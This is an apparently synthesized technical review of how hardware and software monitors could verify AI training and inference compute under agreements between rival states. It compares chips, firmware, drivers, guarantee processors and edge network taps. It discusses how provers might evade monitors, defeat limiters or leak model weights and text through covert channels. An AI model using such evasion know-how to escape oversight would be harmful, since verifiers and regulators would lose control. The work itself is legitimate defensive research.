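Two correct calculations of the same sum can give different answers. Just above 2,048, 16-bit floating-point arithmetic can't represent odd numbers, so the next number it can represent is 2,050. If the chip adds 1 to 2,048, it rounds the result, 2,049, back to 2,048, and adding another 1 gives 2,048 again. If the chip adds the two 1s first, it gets 2,050.

Accelerators usually keep their running sums in a more precise format, so the differences are smaller, but the order of addition still affects the result. That order can depend on the kernel, the tile size and how many requests the server processes together. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that this is why a language model can answer the same prompt differently even when the software always picks the most likely token. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the software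 picks, and the rest of the answer may then diverge.

Baker and colleagues identify six obstacles to exact replication of inference and propose a remedy for each:

| Source of variation | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Deliberate randomness, such as in the choice of tokens | Record the random seeds and share them |
| Choice of experts that depends on the other requests in a batch | Re-run whole batches |
| Rounding that depends on the order of addition | Use integers, or deterministic hardware and software |
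| Overflow, if the chip replaces a number that is too large with the largest it can store | Let such numbers wrap around instead |
| Different rounding procedures | Agree on one procedure |
| Hardware faults | Repeat calculations that differ greatly |

They conclude that exact replication of inference is feasible. Training is harder to convert to integers, but Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini models on fully deterministic infrastructure, with the help of TPUs.

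Determinism can slow inference. *LLM-42* notes that fixing the order of addition for every token takes away some of the parallelism that makes GPUs fast, though the inference programs vLLM and SGLang now offer this approach. *LLM-42* instead generates tokens quickly, checks them reproducibly with the same model, and goes back if the results differ. Users see only the checked tokens.

A verifier could also accept small differences. *TAO* (2025) does this for a single declared operator, so it suits a compute graph. A challenger recomputes the operator's output and compares each number with the prover's. In one version, each difference must stay below a theoretical limit for that operator. In the other, a committee reruns the operator and votes on whether the pattern of errors falls within thresholds set from earlier measurements.

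The tolerance has to be wide because there are so many checks. Suppose a chip launches 61,000 kernels a second, a realistic rate for some inference, and the guarantee processor checks 1 percent of them. If an honest result failed one check in a million, each chip would raise a false alarm about every 27 minutes. Repeating a failed check would remove alarms caused by transient faults, but not those caused by a systematic difference in rounding. But a wide tolerance also allows small deliberate changes.

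A verifier replaying inference must also draw random numbers at the same steps as the prover. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives the example of Ollama, a program for running models. If Ollama's filters leave only one possible token, it takes that token without drawing a random number. If the verifier's program draws one anyway, its random numbers will be out of step with Ollama's for the rest of the text. *DiFR* (2025) replays inference with shared random numbers and can detect subtle errors in how a provider has configured a model. But it has not been tested with speculative decoding, a common technique in which a quick method proposes several tokens and the main model checks them. Each variant of speculative decoding would need a slightly different checking procedure and perhaps additional records.

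### How large would the log be?

Petrie and Aarne estimate that an accelerator runs 10 kernels a second and that 1 KB can describe each one. That gives 10 KB a second per chip, or 1 GB a second for 100,000 chips working together.

Measurements suggest a much higher launch rate. In *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026), Llama-3-8B took 5.27 milliseconds to generate a token for a single user. Its successor Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same number of blocks, needs about 323 launches per token, according to *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*. The two studies used different software, but together they suggest about 61,000 launches a second, about 6,000 times the estimate.

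Large training runs use longer kernels, but 10 kernels a second is too low for them as well. At that rate, each kernel would have to perform about 100 trillion operations to keep an H100 fully busy, which is 90 times as many as the widening layer performs. The table compares the resulting logs.

| Case | Entries a second per chip | Log per chip | Log for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie and Aarne's estimate | 10 | 10 KB/s | 1 GB/s |
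| Multiplications the size of the widening layer, at peak | 900 | 0.9 MB/s | 90 GB/s |
| Llama inference for one user, 1 KB per launch | 61,000 | 61 MB/s | 6.1 TB/s |
| The same inference, one 50-byte entry per token | 190 | 10 KB/s | 1 GB/s |

An ordinary solid-state drive could write 61 MB a second, but Petrie and Aarne also want each guarantee processor to store months of logs. A month of logs takes up 26 GB at their rate and about 160 TB at the measured rate.

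The last row of the table shows that most entries repeat earlier ones, so a device could store the sequence for one token in full and then record only that the chip had repeated it, along with any changes. Mixture-of-experts models would benefit less. *TaxBreak* found that they launch 8 to 11 times as many kernels per token as comparable dense models, and their sequence can vary with the choice of experts. But they constantly reuse the same few kernels, so a short reference could replace most of each 1 KB description.

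Collecting the whole graph in one place would still be impractical for a large cluster, so Petrie and Aarne expect the guarantee processors to analyse it jointly, perhaps each time the developer saves the weights. Each processor would keep only the facts that matter for the rule.

### Counting operations across a cluster

For a cap on training compute, a device needs to store very little information. Petrie and Aarne describe a method in which each device counts the operations of its own accelerator, using performance counters, the kernels' code or power measurements. The device attaches a tally to any data it sends, so that the receiver has a record of how much work could have influenced that data.

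A single running total would not work. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to accelerator B. B performs 1,000 more and returns its result with a total of 3,000. If A adds this to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have performed only 3,000 operations.

The solution is to keep a separate count for every accelerator:

1. Each accelerator restarts to clear its memory. Its device chooses a new session number and sets its count to zero.
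2. The device attaches its complete list of counts to any data that it sends.
3. The receiving device adds any accelerators that are missing from its own list. If an accelerator appears on both lists, it keeps the higher count.

In the example, B returns the list "A: 2,000, B: 1,000". A already has 2,000 under its own name, so it adds only B's 1,000 and gets the correct total of 3,000.

A list for a million accelerators would take up about 30 MB, which Petrie and Aarne consider small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange. But it would be a burden on shorter messages. The output of one transformer block for 8,192 tokens is 67 MB, and the full list would make that message almost 50% longer. Petrie and Aarne suggest that intermediate devices could summarise groups of accelerators.

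Data from outside the cluster has no tally and might contain the results of earlier computing. The devices could hash it and require an auditor to confirm where it came from, or hold it back for a set time. If each workload may use up to 10^26 operations and outside data must wait three months, a developer who tried to reach 10^27 in stages would spend more than two years waiting. Small amounts of unexplained data could enter immediately, as long as the devices tracked the total.

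This rule requires hardly any interpretation, because the devices don't need to recognise a model, name an operator or distinguish training from inference. However, they count all the work that could have influenced a result, which differs from the legal total. Their count would often be too high under the European Commission's guidelines, because it includes everything the chips did since they restarted, even repeated forward passes and safety tests. It could also be too low. Petrie and Aarne note that it may omit work towards messages that a chip never sends, such as failed attempts to write synthetic data.

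### Accurate but uninformative declarations

Checking most rules takes more than a tally. Suppose a prover's compute graph is completely accurate, and each entry gives only an operation, some addresses and some sizes. Every recomputed sample will match, but the verifier will learn nothing above the level of the operators.

That is still enough for some terms. With a trustworthy graph, a verifier can distinguish training from inference by following the weights from one batch to the next, even if the prover has not labelled them. Petrie and Aarne expect that counting linked accelerators and operations will be relatively straightforward once the graph exists. They hope to later detect gradient descent and reinforcement learning, measure the length of a model's chains of thought, and confirm that evaluations ran properly. They allow 4 person-years for the basic checks and at least 10 to explore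 the more sophisticated ones.

If the prover gives an array a label that refers to the outside world, such as "medical textbooks", the verifier can't test the label by recomputing the multiplications, because the arithmetic is equally correct for any text. The verifier needs other evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover could show where a random sample of the data appears in a large public dataset, name the third party that supplied the data, or hand over the program that generated it. They acknowledge that these sources could be compromised.

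Petrie and colleagues describe how guarantee processors could combine detailed "receipts" into general claims. Three receipts might show that devices A, B and C contributed X, Y and Z operations to a result. A higher-level receipt would give only the sum, and one above that would state only that the sum was below a limit. This protects the prover's secrets, but a machine must be able to derive the general claim from the details. It can't if nobody has defined the claim precisely, which may be true of some ideas of a "safe" model.

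The fallback is for a person to read the detailed receipts. Petrie and colleagues suggest doing this in a controlled room, where the prover watches the inspector and the inspector can take away only what they remember. An AI agent might eventually do this job and report only its conclusion. Until then, the prover has to reveal the most about its work for the rules that are hardest to define.

### An interface that fixes the meaning

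Another way to make declarations informative is to restrict how developers can use the hardware. In Petrie and Aarne's framework-based option, developers can reach the accelerator only through an approved software library. For example, the library might have a function called `train`, which takes a model, a dataset and an optimizer. A developer declares a training run by calling this function. The library chooses the kernels itself, so it can identify them as part of a training run, count the model's weights and detect when the run has reached a cap.

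The library can also leave functions out. If it offers no way to change a model's weights, developers can't train with it. If it accepts only static declarations, they can't write loops whose length depends on the data. These limits make checks more robust and avoid false alarms, because the forbidden workloads are impossible to write.

But the library would have to omit general matrix multiplication, as would a list of approved kernels that rules out training. That would seriously restrict developers of fused attention kernels and megakernels, who get their speed by controlling low-level details. Adapting PyTorch would spare developers from learning a new library, but Petrie and Aarne point out that PyTorch's code could contain vulnerabilities because nobody designed it for this security role.

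Baker and colleagues propose a lighter restriction that applies only to the code a verifier re-runs. The prover divides its training program into functions with fixed roles. The forward pass and loss function measure the error L on a batch of data X, the backward pass calculates the gradient g, and an update rule u changes the weights W:

- gᵢ = the gradient of L(Wᵢ, Xᵢ) with respect to the weights
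- Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ)

The verifier runs each function separately and gives it only the inputs that its role requires. The update rule, for instance, receives gradients but no training data. It must also be simple, perhaps under 10,000 characters of Python, which is more than enough for Adam. The verifier can check the gradients with its own backward pass and then focus on the forward pass and loss function, where the prover has the most freedom.

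The prover can keep its own fast kernels for everyday use and submit this version alongside them, and the verifier checks that the two versions give sufficiently similar results. This is extra work for developers. The functions still specify the role of each array but not what its numbers represent.

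## Which layer should interpret the workload: silicon, firmware, driver or a separate device?

Checking a declaration requires a monitor. Researchers studying virtual machines put theirs in the hypervisor because it ran beneath the system they distrusted. For an accelerator, the monitor could be in the chip's circuitry, its firmware or the driver on the host computer, all of which handle the workload, or in a separate device that a verifier attaches.

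We can compare these layers by what a monitor there can read, who can alter it, how quickly its owners can update it when developers change their software, how much it slows the accelerator, and whom both parties have to trust.

### Counters and programmable circuits

Accelerators already contain performance counters, small circuits that count events such as arithmetic operations and memory accesses. They run alongside the computation and barely slow it. A counter of matrix instructions would rise by about 268 million for each of the three multiplications that train the widening layer. It can therefore measure the total for a cap on computation, but it can't distinguish training from inference.

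Counters also record only the events that the chip's designers chose. *IPU* (McDougall, Wadle and colleagues, 2023) presents an "introspection processing unit", designed at the University of Wisconsin–Madison to make this kind of monitoring more flexible. This tiny processor sits next to one block of a chip, such as a GPU core, and receives up to 32 signals from it. Engineers have to choose the signals before manufacture, but they can load new analysis programs at any time afterwards. The unit can't send signals back into the block. If data arrives while the unit is busy, the unit discards it and the block keeps running.

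One of three case studies used a simulated Nvidia GPU. Three signals showed whether a core's ordinary arithmetic units, its matrix units and its memory system were active. A two-line program counted the active cycles in windows of 256 cycles, which last less than 0.2 microseconds. In matrix multiplications of 21 shapes, some parts of the core were often idle while others worked, so a designer could look for ways to overlap their work.

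The simpler version of the unit adds about 0.6 percent to the area of a GPU core and used 4.7 milliwatts in this test. The more powerful version, which includes reconfigurable logic, added 0.7 percent to the area of a group of CPU cores and used 20.8 milliwatts. McDougall and colleagues summarise the overhead as under 1 percent of area and under 25 milliwatts, but the power figure is for one unit. Putting a simple unit in each of a GPU's 108 cores would use about half a watt in total, which is still very little. The figures come from circuit designs and simulations, because nobody had manufactured the unit.

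McDougall and colleagues want to help chip designers, who rarely find out what their customers run. A verifier has a similar problem and could use the same circuits. For example, the circuits could make a histogram of the numbers leaving the matrix units, which might help to identify gradients because they are often small. But a verifier can't tell from one core's signals where an array came from or what the next kernel does with it. The verifier would also have to make sure that the data the circuits discard contains nothing important.

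A larger obstacle is that McDougall and colleagues expect the units to be off in "untrusted deployments", just as confidential modes on today's chips turn off monitoring to protect users. Verification between rivals is an untrusted deployment, so the verifier would need the units to stay on where their designers expect them to be off.

New circuits also take a long time to reach data centres. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding them to all the leading accelerator designs would take 1 to 4 years. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so a project that began in January 2027 would finish between late 2030 and late 2034. The programs on an introspection unit could change much faster, but a rule that needed an extra signal would require another generation of chips.

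### The GPU System Processor and signed firmware

Firmware can observe more of the workload without new circuits. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each Nvidia GPU contains 10 to 40 small processor cores for managing the chip. Some of them form the GPU System Processor, which communicates with the driver and can reportedly access everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. Its firmware could in principle read kernels, their arguments and their arrays directly from the accelerator's memory.

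Firmware on the GPU System Processor would have little time to interpret each kernel launch. Programs on Nvidia's systems normally put launch commands in a queue that the hardware reads directly, so the processor does not have to handle each one. If it did, the rate of 61,000 launches a second estimated earlier would leave it 16 microseconds per launch. That might be enough to look up a hash or update a tally, but CuLifter, the tool that turns machine code into a typed program, needed about 1.5 seconds per kernel on an ordinary processor. The firmware would therefore have to rely on analysis done in advance on another computer.

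With secure boot, only the holder of the signing key can approve new firmware, and rollback protection stops anyone from reinstalling an old version with known flaws. The manufacturer usually holds the key, which is a problem if the manufacturer is based in one of the rival states. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a device could instead require signatures from several parties, such as three out of five. Changing a number in a settings file might need fewer signatures than replacing the whole program.

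Engineers could distribute new firmware within weeks, but several governments might take much longer to approve it. Meanwhile, developers might introduce a new attention kernel or number format that the old firmware can't interpret. A prover might also refuse to install an update. Petrie and Aarne describe a remedy in which accelerators stop working unless they regularly receive a licence that specifies the oldest firmware version allowed. If licences last three months, a prover can delay an update for up to three months. Shorter licences reduce the delay but give operators more work.

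Signatures don't make firmware fully trustworthy. Petrie and Aarne note that secure boot doesn't completely resist physical attacks, and that auditors would find it harder to check firmware on a proprietary chip than on a processor built for auditing. Baker and colleagues add that a chip may let its owner turn off secure boot, so the verifier needs evidence that the approved firmware was running the whole time. Security experts they interviewed often recommended a separate part of the chip used only for security. Nvidia's GPUs instead have the GPU System Processor, which is more general.

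### The driver and the host

A monitor on the host computer has access to the most information about the workload. The driver handles the compiled kernels and their arguments, and most of what compilation removes is still on the same machine, so the monitor has much less to reconstruct. The host may also hold customer accounts.

Developers can update a monitor on the host as quickly as they update PyTorch, but a prover can alter it just as quickly. A developer on Nvidia's forum reported that a GPU can pass Nvidia's attestation while running with a modified driver.

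Confidential computing partly protects the host's records. Petrie and Aarne describe a system from the company EQTY Lab in which hardware keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software at the start of a job. A temporary key then signs any code or data that the developer loads later. An auditor who receives the full logs can check that the declared software ran. However, the developer can still run other software outside the system, and a verifier would need another method, such as compute accounting, to detect that a record is missing.

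Petrie and Aarne think this level of security may be enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it. They don't expect it to withstand a sophisticated opponent with unlimited physical access. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and hardware-based trust. They suggest reducing the amount of software that could contain flaws. Some hypervisors have only tens of thousands of lines of code, and an operating system that only ran AI workloads could leave out many drivers and all graphics code.

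### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021, gamers were struggling to buy graphics cards, partly because miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum wanted them too. In February, Nvidia announced that the driver for its new RTX 3060 would detect specific attributes of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the card's mining speed by about half. A company spokesman said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware would prevent people from removing the limit. In May, Nvidia extended the limiter to three other models, but only to newly made cards.

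By mid-2022, miners could run the affected cards at full speed, a few months before Ethereum stopped using mining altogether.

The limiter had an easier task than a monitor for AI would have. Every Ethereum miner had to compute the same public function, which made 64 pseudo-random reads from a dataset of more than 4 GB for each attempt. AI training has no single algorithm like this, and most of its arithmetic also occurs in inference. The limiter still did not last, even though it combined three layers that a single company controlled and could design to work together.

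In other ways, the comparison is too pessimistic. Miners could work on removing the limit in private, without needing to hide that they were doing so, and could try as often as they liked. A state that wanted to remain in an agreement would have to avoid being noticed, and inspectors could visit its data centres. Still, the card's owner had physical possession and a financial motive, as a prover would. The case is a reason to doubt a monitor whose only protection is inside a chip that the prover keeps.

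### A guarantee processor on the data path

Petrie and Aarne prefer to put the monitor in a separate guarantee processor. They want its design to be open, so rival parties can compare a random sample of finished chips with the published plans. An accelerator's manufacturer would be unlikely to reveal that much about its main product. For extra protection, three guarantee processors from different manufacturers could run the same checks and take a majority vote.

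They compare several locations for the processor, or for firmware that does the same job:

| Location | What it could read | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| On the accelerator chip | The chip's internal state | Needs the manufacturer's help, and outsiders can't easily audit it |
| In the accelerator's main memory | Weights, gradients and other stored arrays | Today's memory chips have little or no programmable logic |
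| In the network controller | Traffic to other servers, and possibly the accelerator's memory | Must keep up with very fast traffic |
| In the server's management module | Power use, and possibly the accelerator's memory | Is not on the main data path, so false readings are easier to supply |

Petrie and Aarne consider the network controller the most promising component for an outside group to modify. It connects each server to the rest of the cluster, and data centres can replace it without replacing the accelerator. Amazon already fits its own controllers in Nvidia's NVL72 systems, which connect 72 GPUs in one rack. If all data entering or leaving the accelerator must pass through the guarantee processor, the processor can monitor or block that data while treating the accelerator as a black box. They call this an interlock.

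An interlock can also control which accelerators work together. Each guarantee processor encrypts outgoing data and gives the key only to approved recipients, so the set of keys shows which chips can exchange data. This would help to enforce a limit on the size of a training cluster without interpreting kernels.

An interlock needs more computation the closer it is to the arithmetic, because more data passes through it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting and authenticating one byte takes about 75 simple operations. Doing this for the 128 GB per second that an H100 can exchange with the rest of its server would require about 0.5 percent of the chip's 8-bit computing power. The figure is 3 percent for the 900 GB per second on its direct links to other GPUs, and 11 percent for all traffic to its main memory. Dedicated circuits could do the work more efficiently, but they would have to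 handle the same volumes of data.

A network controller is cheaper because most of the data never reaches it. Accelerators in the same server or rack can exchange data over direct links, and each accelerator's memory traffic stays on board. The guarantee processor would therefore have to read samples of memory separately. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated prover might be able to falsify these readings, and that Nvidia's confidential mode currently blocks outside devices from making them. They leave open how hard it would be to falsify a whole compute graph if the network traffic was accurate but the memory readings were not.

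Larger groups of directly connected chips make this weakness more serious. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, notes that Google's TPU pods can contain more than 9,000 accelerators before traffic has to leave the pod. An entire frontier training run could take place inside one pod without sending any data past a monitor on the links between pods. If each chip were only as fast as an H100, 9,000 of them running at their peak rate could reach the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 operations in about 31 hours.

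If the device fits existing hardware easily, Petrie and Aarne expect deployment within 2 to 4 years. If not, it would have to wait for new accelerators, with the longer delays described above. They estimate 10 to 40 person-years to design the guarantee processor, and another 2 to 10 to adapt a tamper-evident enclosure. Cloud companies also have their own network management and encryption systems, which would be possible but expensive to replace.

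### Verified system software on the chips

Baker and colleagues propose several independent layers of verification, any of which could detect violations if the others failed. In one layer, approved system software signs certificates about each workload. The main advantage of this layer is that the software can examine code, kernels and memory directly. External devices have to infer some of this, which makes mistakes and evasion more likely.

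The software is only as trustworthy as the hardware it runs on, and Baker and colleagues are pessimistic about current hardware. Chip companies have an incentive to put speed and early release ahead of security, and individual researchers with small budgets have broken leading companies' security features. If the parties were the United States and China, one of them might also distrust the chip's designer and factory. Firmware updates can't fix a flaw in the circuits, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

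The parties could inspect the hardware instead of trusting it. An inspector would choose chips at random, remove their layers one at a time, scan each layer with an electron microscope and compare the result with the declared design. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, but inspectors could examine many copies in parallel or concentrate on the part that handles security. They would also have to check the declared design for hidden functions, which would require the designer to reveal a lot. Baker and colleagues rate several of the steps as challenging.

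They therefore add layers that use separate devices, including the network taps described earlier. The parties could design such taps mainly for security and fit them to existing hardware, but they would still face the problem of interpreting the logged kernels. The taps are easier to trust than the chips, but on-chip software provides better information, so it makes sense to develop both.

### Reading text at the edge of the data centre

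*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system that does not rely on trusting any AI chip. It also recommends that researchers stop prioritizing general-purpose processors or accelerators that two rival states could both trust. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, but according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

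Cheap, simple taps would instead record what enters and leaves a group of servers. For a chatbot, this traffic includes the user's prompt and the model's answer. Cankaya expects text at the level of tokens to be the most meaningful evidence available. The arrays that pass between accelerators have little meaning on their own, whereas a person or an AI model can read a conversation and look for a forbidden use. The procedure starts at the top of the ladder of description and mostly bypasses the kernels:

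1. A tap calculates hashes of all the traffic on the link, without interpreting it, and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
2. The prover keeps the original data and a list that states what each group of hashes represents, such as one answer to one request.
3. The verifier later picks a random sample of hashes. The prover submits the matching data to an isolated set of computers inside its own data centre.
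4. At least three systems, trusted respectively by the prover, the verifier and a third party, repeat the declared inference and check the text against the rules. A verdict leaves the room only if the systems agree.

The systems can repeat the inference on ordinary AI chips that don't need to be trusted. These chips receive the inputs but not the prover's claimed answer, and a small, simple device compares their output with that answer. The prover splits the light in the optical fibre to monitor everything the verifier's equipment sends out. Both sides have to trust the splitters and a few other analogue parts, which contain no software and are much easier to inspect than a processor.

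Sampling works well here. If 1 percent of requests break a rule, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one violation, however large the data centre is. The evaluators still have to recognise the violation when they read it.

The traffic at the edge is also light. Cankaya estimates that 256 H100s serving a model like DeepSeek's would write about 385,000 tokens a second. At 250 bytes per token, including formatting, this comes to 96 MB per second. The same GPUs can read and write memory about nine million times as fast. Even if the traffic were 100 times the estimate, taps for a site with 200,000 GPUs would cost about $885,000, or 0.01 percent of the $9.3 billion that a comparable data centre cost. Taps on the optical links between accelerators would cost more, roughly 0.2 to 1.5 percent of the data centre's cost.

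Similar equipment already exists. Cankaya cites the German stock exchange, which used 60 programmable devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic. The draft treats deployment within weeks or months as a requirement, but nobody has yet demonstrated a complete system. One missing part is a tap whose fixed circuits also remove hidden signals from the timing and format of the traffic.

Taps at the edge are best suited to inference. In training, the data may enter long before the run starts, the gradients stay inside the cluster, and the finished weights may never leave. Cankaya says monitoring training would require either a boundary around the whole training cluster or additional taps on the storage and accelerator networks. Taps on the storage network would show which datasets a run reads and when it saves its weights. The accelerator network carries gradients, which mean little on their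 own but can help identify a particular computation. But many links inside the newest racks are copper, and a verifier can't split the signal in a copper cable as it can in a fibre.

The approach also depends on keeping the boundary closed. Cankaya roughly estimates that about 100 bits a second might still get through the edge taps unnoticed, and calls the lack of measurements the most important unknown. At that rate, leaking a model with 7 billion 4-bit weights would take almost nine years, but about six tokens of text could get out every second. Limiting leaks to this rate might therefore be enough to enforce a rule against stealing models while still allowing some undeclared use of one.

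Encryption inside confidential computing systems could also stop even the prover from supplying readable data. A tap reveals nothing about a data centre the verifier doesn't know about. Baker and colleagues suggest handling hidden sites separately, for example by tracking a sample of chips from the factory until they are destroyed.

### Comparing the layers

The table applies the five questions to each option. The costs in speed assume that the monitor does only the work described above.

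| Layer | What a monitor can read | Who can alter it | Time to update | Effect on speed | Whom both parties must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | Events and signals that engineers chose in advance | The designer and factory | Years for new signals, days for new analysis programs | Almost none | The designer and factory |
| Firmware | Potentially the whole chip | Whoever controls the signing keys | Weeks, plus the time to agree | Small for tallies, large if it analyses every launch | The key holders and the chip's security |
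| Driver and host | Source code, operators, kernels and data | The prover | Days | Small, but up to 13 percent in tests with confidential mode | The prover, or the makers of the confidential hardware |
| Guarantee processor in the network controller | Traffic between servers and samples of memory | The parties that sign its updates | Weeks, plus the time to agree | Small if it only samples the traffic | The device's makers and its enclosure |
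| Tap at the edge | Prompts, answers and files | Anyone who can tamper with it physically | Rarely for the tap, days for the evaluation software | Very little | Nobody's processor, but both must trust the analogue parts and the seal around the site |

No layer offers both the host's view of the workload and strong protection from the prover. A verifier within one country might accept host software because it can be available soon and the penalties for tampering are credible. Between rival states, a separate device is the better choice for now, because the parties can design it to be inspected and replace it without replacing the accelerators. Firmware and new circuits could later give the device a better view of the chip.

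### Interpreting at the top and measuring at the bottom

Much of this work points towards a compromise in which software high in the stack assigns the meaning, and a simple device lower down only measures the activity and signs the results. Cankaya's design follows this division almost completely, since the taps calculate hashes and all interpretation happens later. Petrie and Aarne's guarantee processor also relies on the prover's declarations but does more of the checking itself.

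Separating the measuring device from the evaluators' software lets evaluators rewrite the software whenever developers adopt a new kind of model, without changing the device. They can also re-examine old records. Cankaya argues that this discourages cheating, because a prover would have to anticipate every method evaluators might invent later.

Suppose a device signs a record of one kernel, with hashes of two input arrays and the result, and a count of 1.1 trillion operations. The prover's software adds a claim that the kernel calculated the weight gradient for a particular layer of a declared model. Together, the record and the claim are useful to a verifier only under several conditions.

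The measurements have to be accurate. A simple device is easier to check than an accelerator, but the verifier still has to trust whoever designed and manufactured its electronics. Even a tap needs a complex signal processor to turn light into bits. If the counter is inside the accelerator, the verifier must trust the accelerator's designer. Using several devices from different suppliers helps if they don't share a flaw.

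The records also have to be complete. A signature shows that a record is genuine, but not that the device recorded everything. An interlock would miss a calculation that stayed inside a rack, and a counter on one chip would not measure work done on other chips. To find the gaps, the verifier would have to add up chip-hours or control every exit from the cluster. Completeness is hardest to achieve in the largest groups of directly linked accelerators, which are also the most useful for training.

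A false description can be detected only if it conflicts with some measurement. If the prover labeled a weight-gradient computation "inference", the data flow in later records would expose the lie. But no hash or count would contradict a false claim about where the training data came from or a customer's purpose. Signing a description proves who made it and when, but not that it is true.

Nobody could store a record of everything, so the device has to measure things that will still matter in several years. Hashes and totals of operations are fairly safe choices. A log of launches is less safe, because a megakernel can turn hundreds of launches into one. Wiring out signals from a particular circuit is riskier still, since nobody can add a forgotten signal after manufacture.

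Finally, both parties have to accept the interpreting software. It needs access to the prover's secrets and must be flexible enough to run new tests, which makes it far more complex than the measuring device. Cankaya acknowledges that this part of the system has the larger attack surface, and relies on isolation, duplicate systems and very short outputs to protect it. Even a refusal to agree can leak one bit of information, so the parties would need to limit how often it happens.

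They would also need a procedure for handling hash mismatches, which might result from cheating, a hardware fault or a mistake in the evaluation software. Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn what typical false alarms look like, and agreeing on steps that gradually reveal more information until the parties find the cause. The checks no longer deter cheating if the prover can blame every mismatch on a fault, but false alarms could destroy the agreement if the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation.
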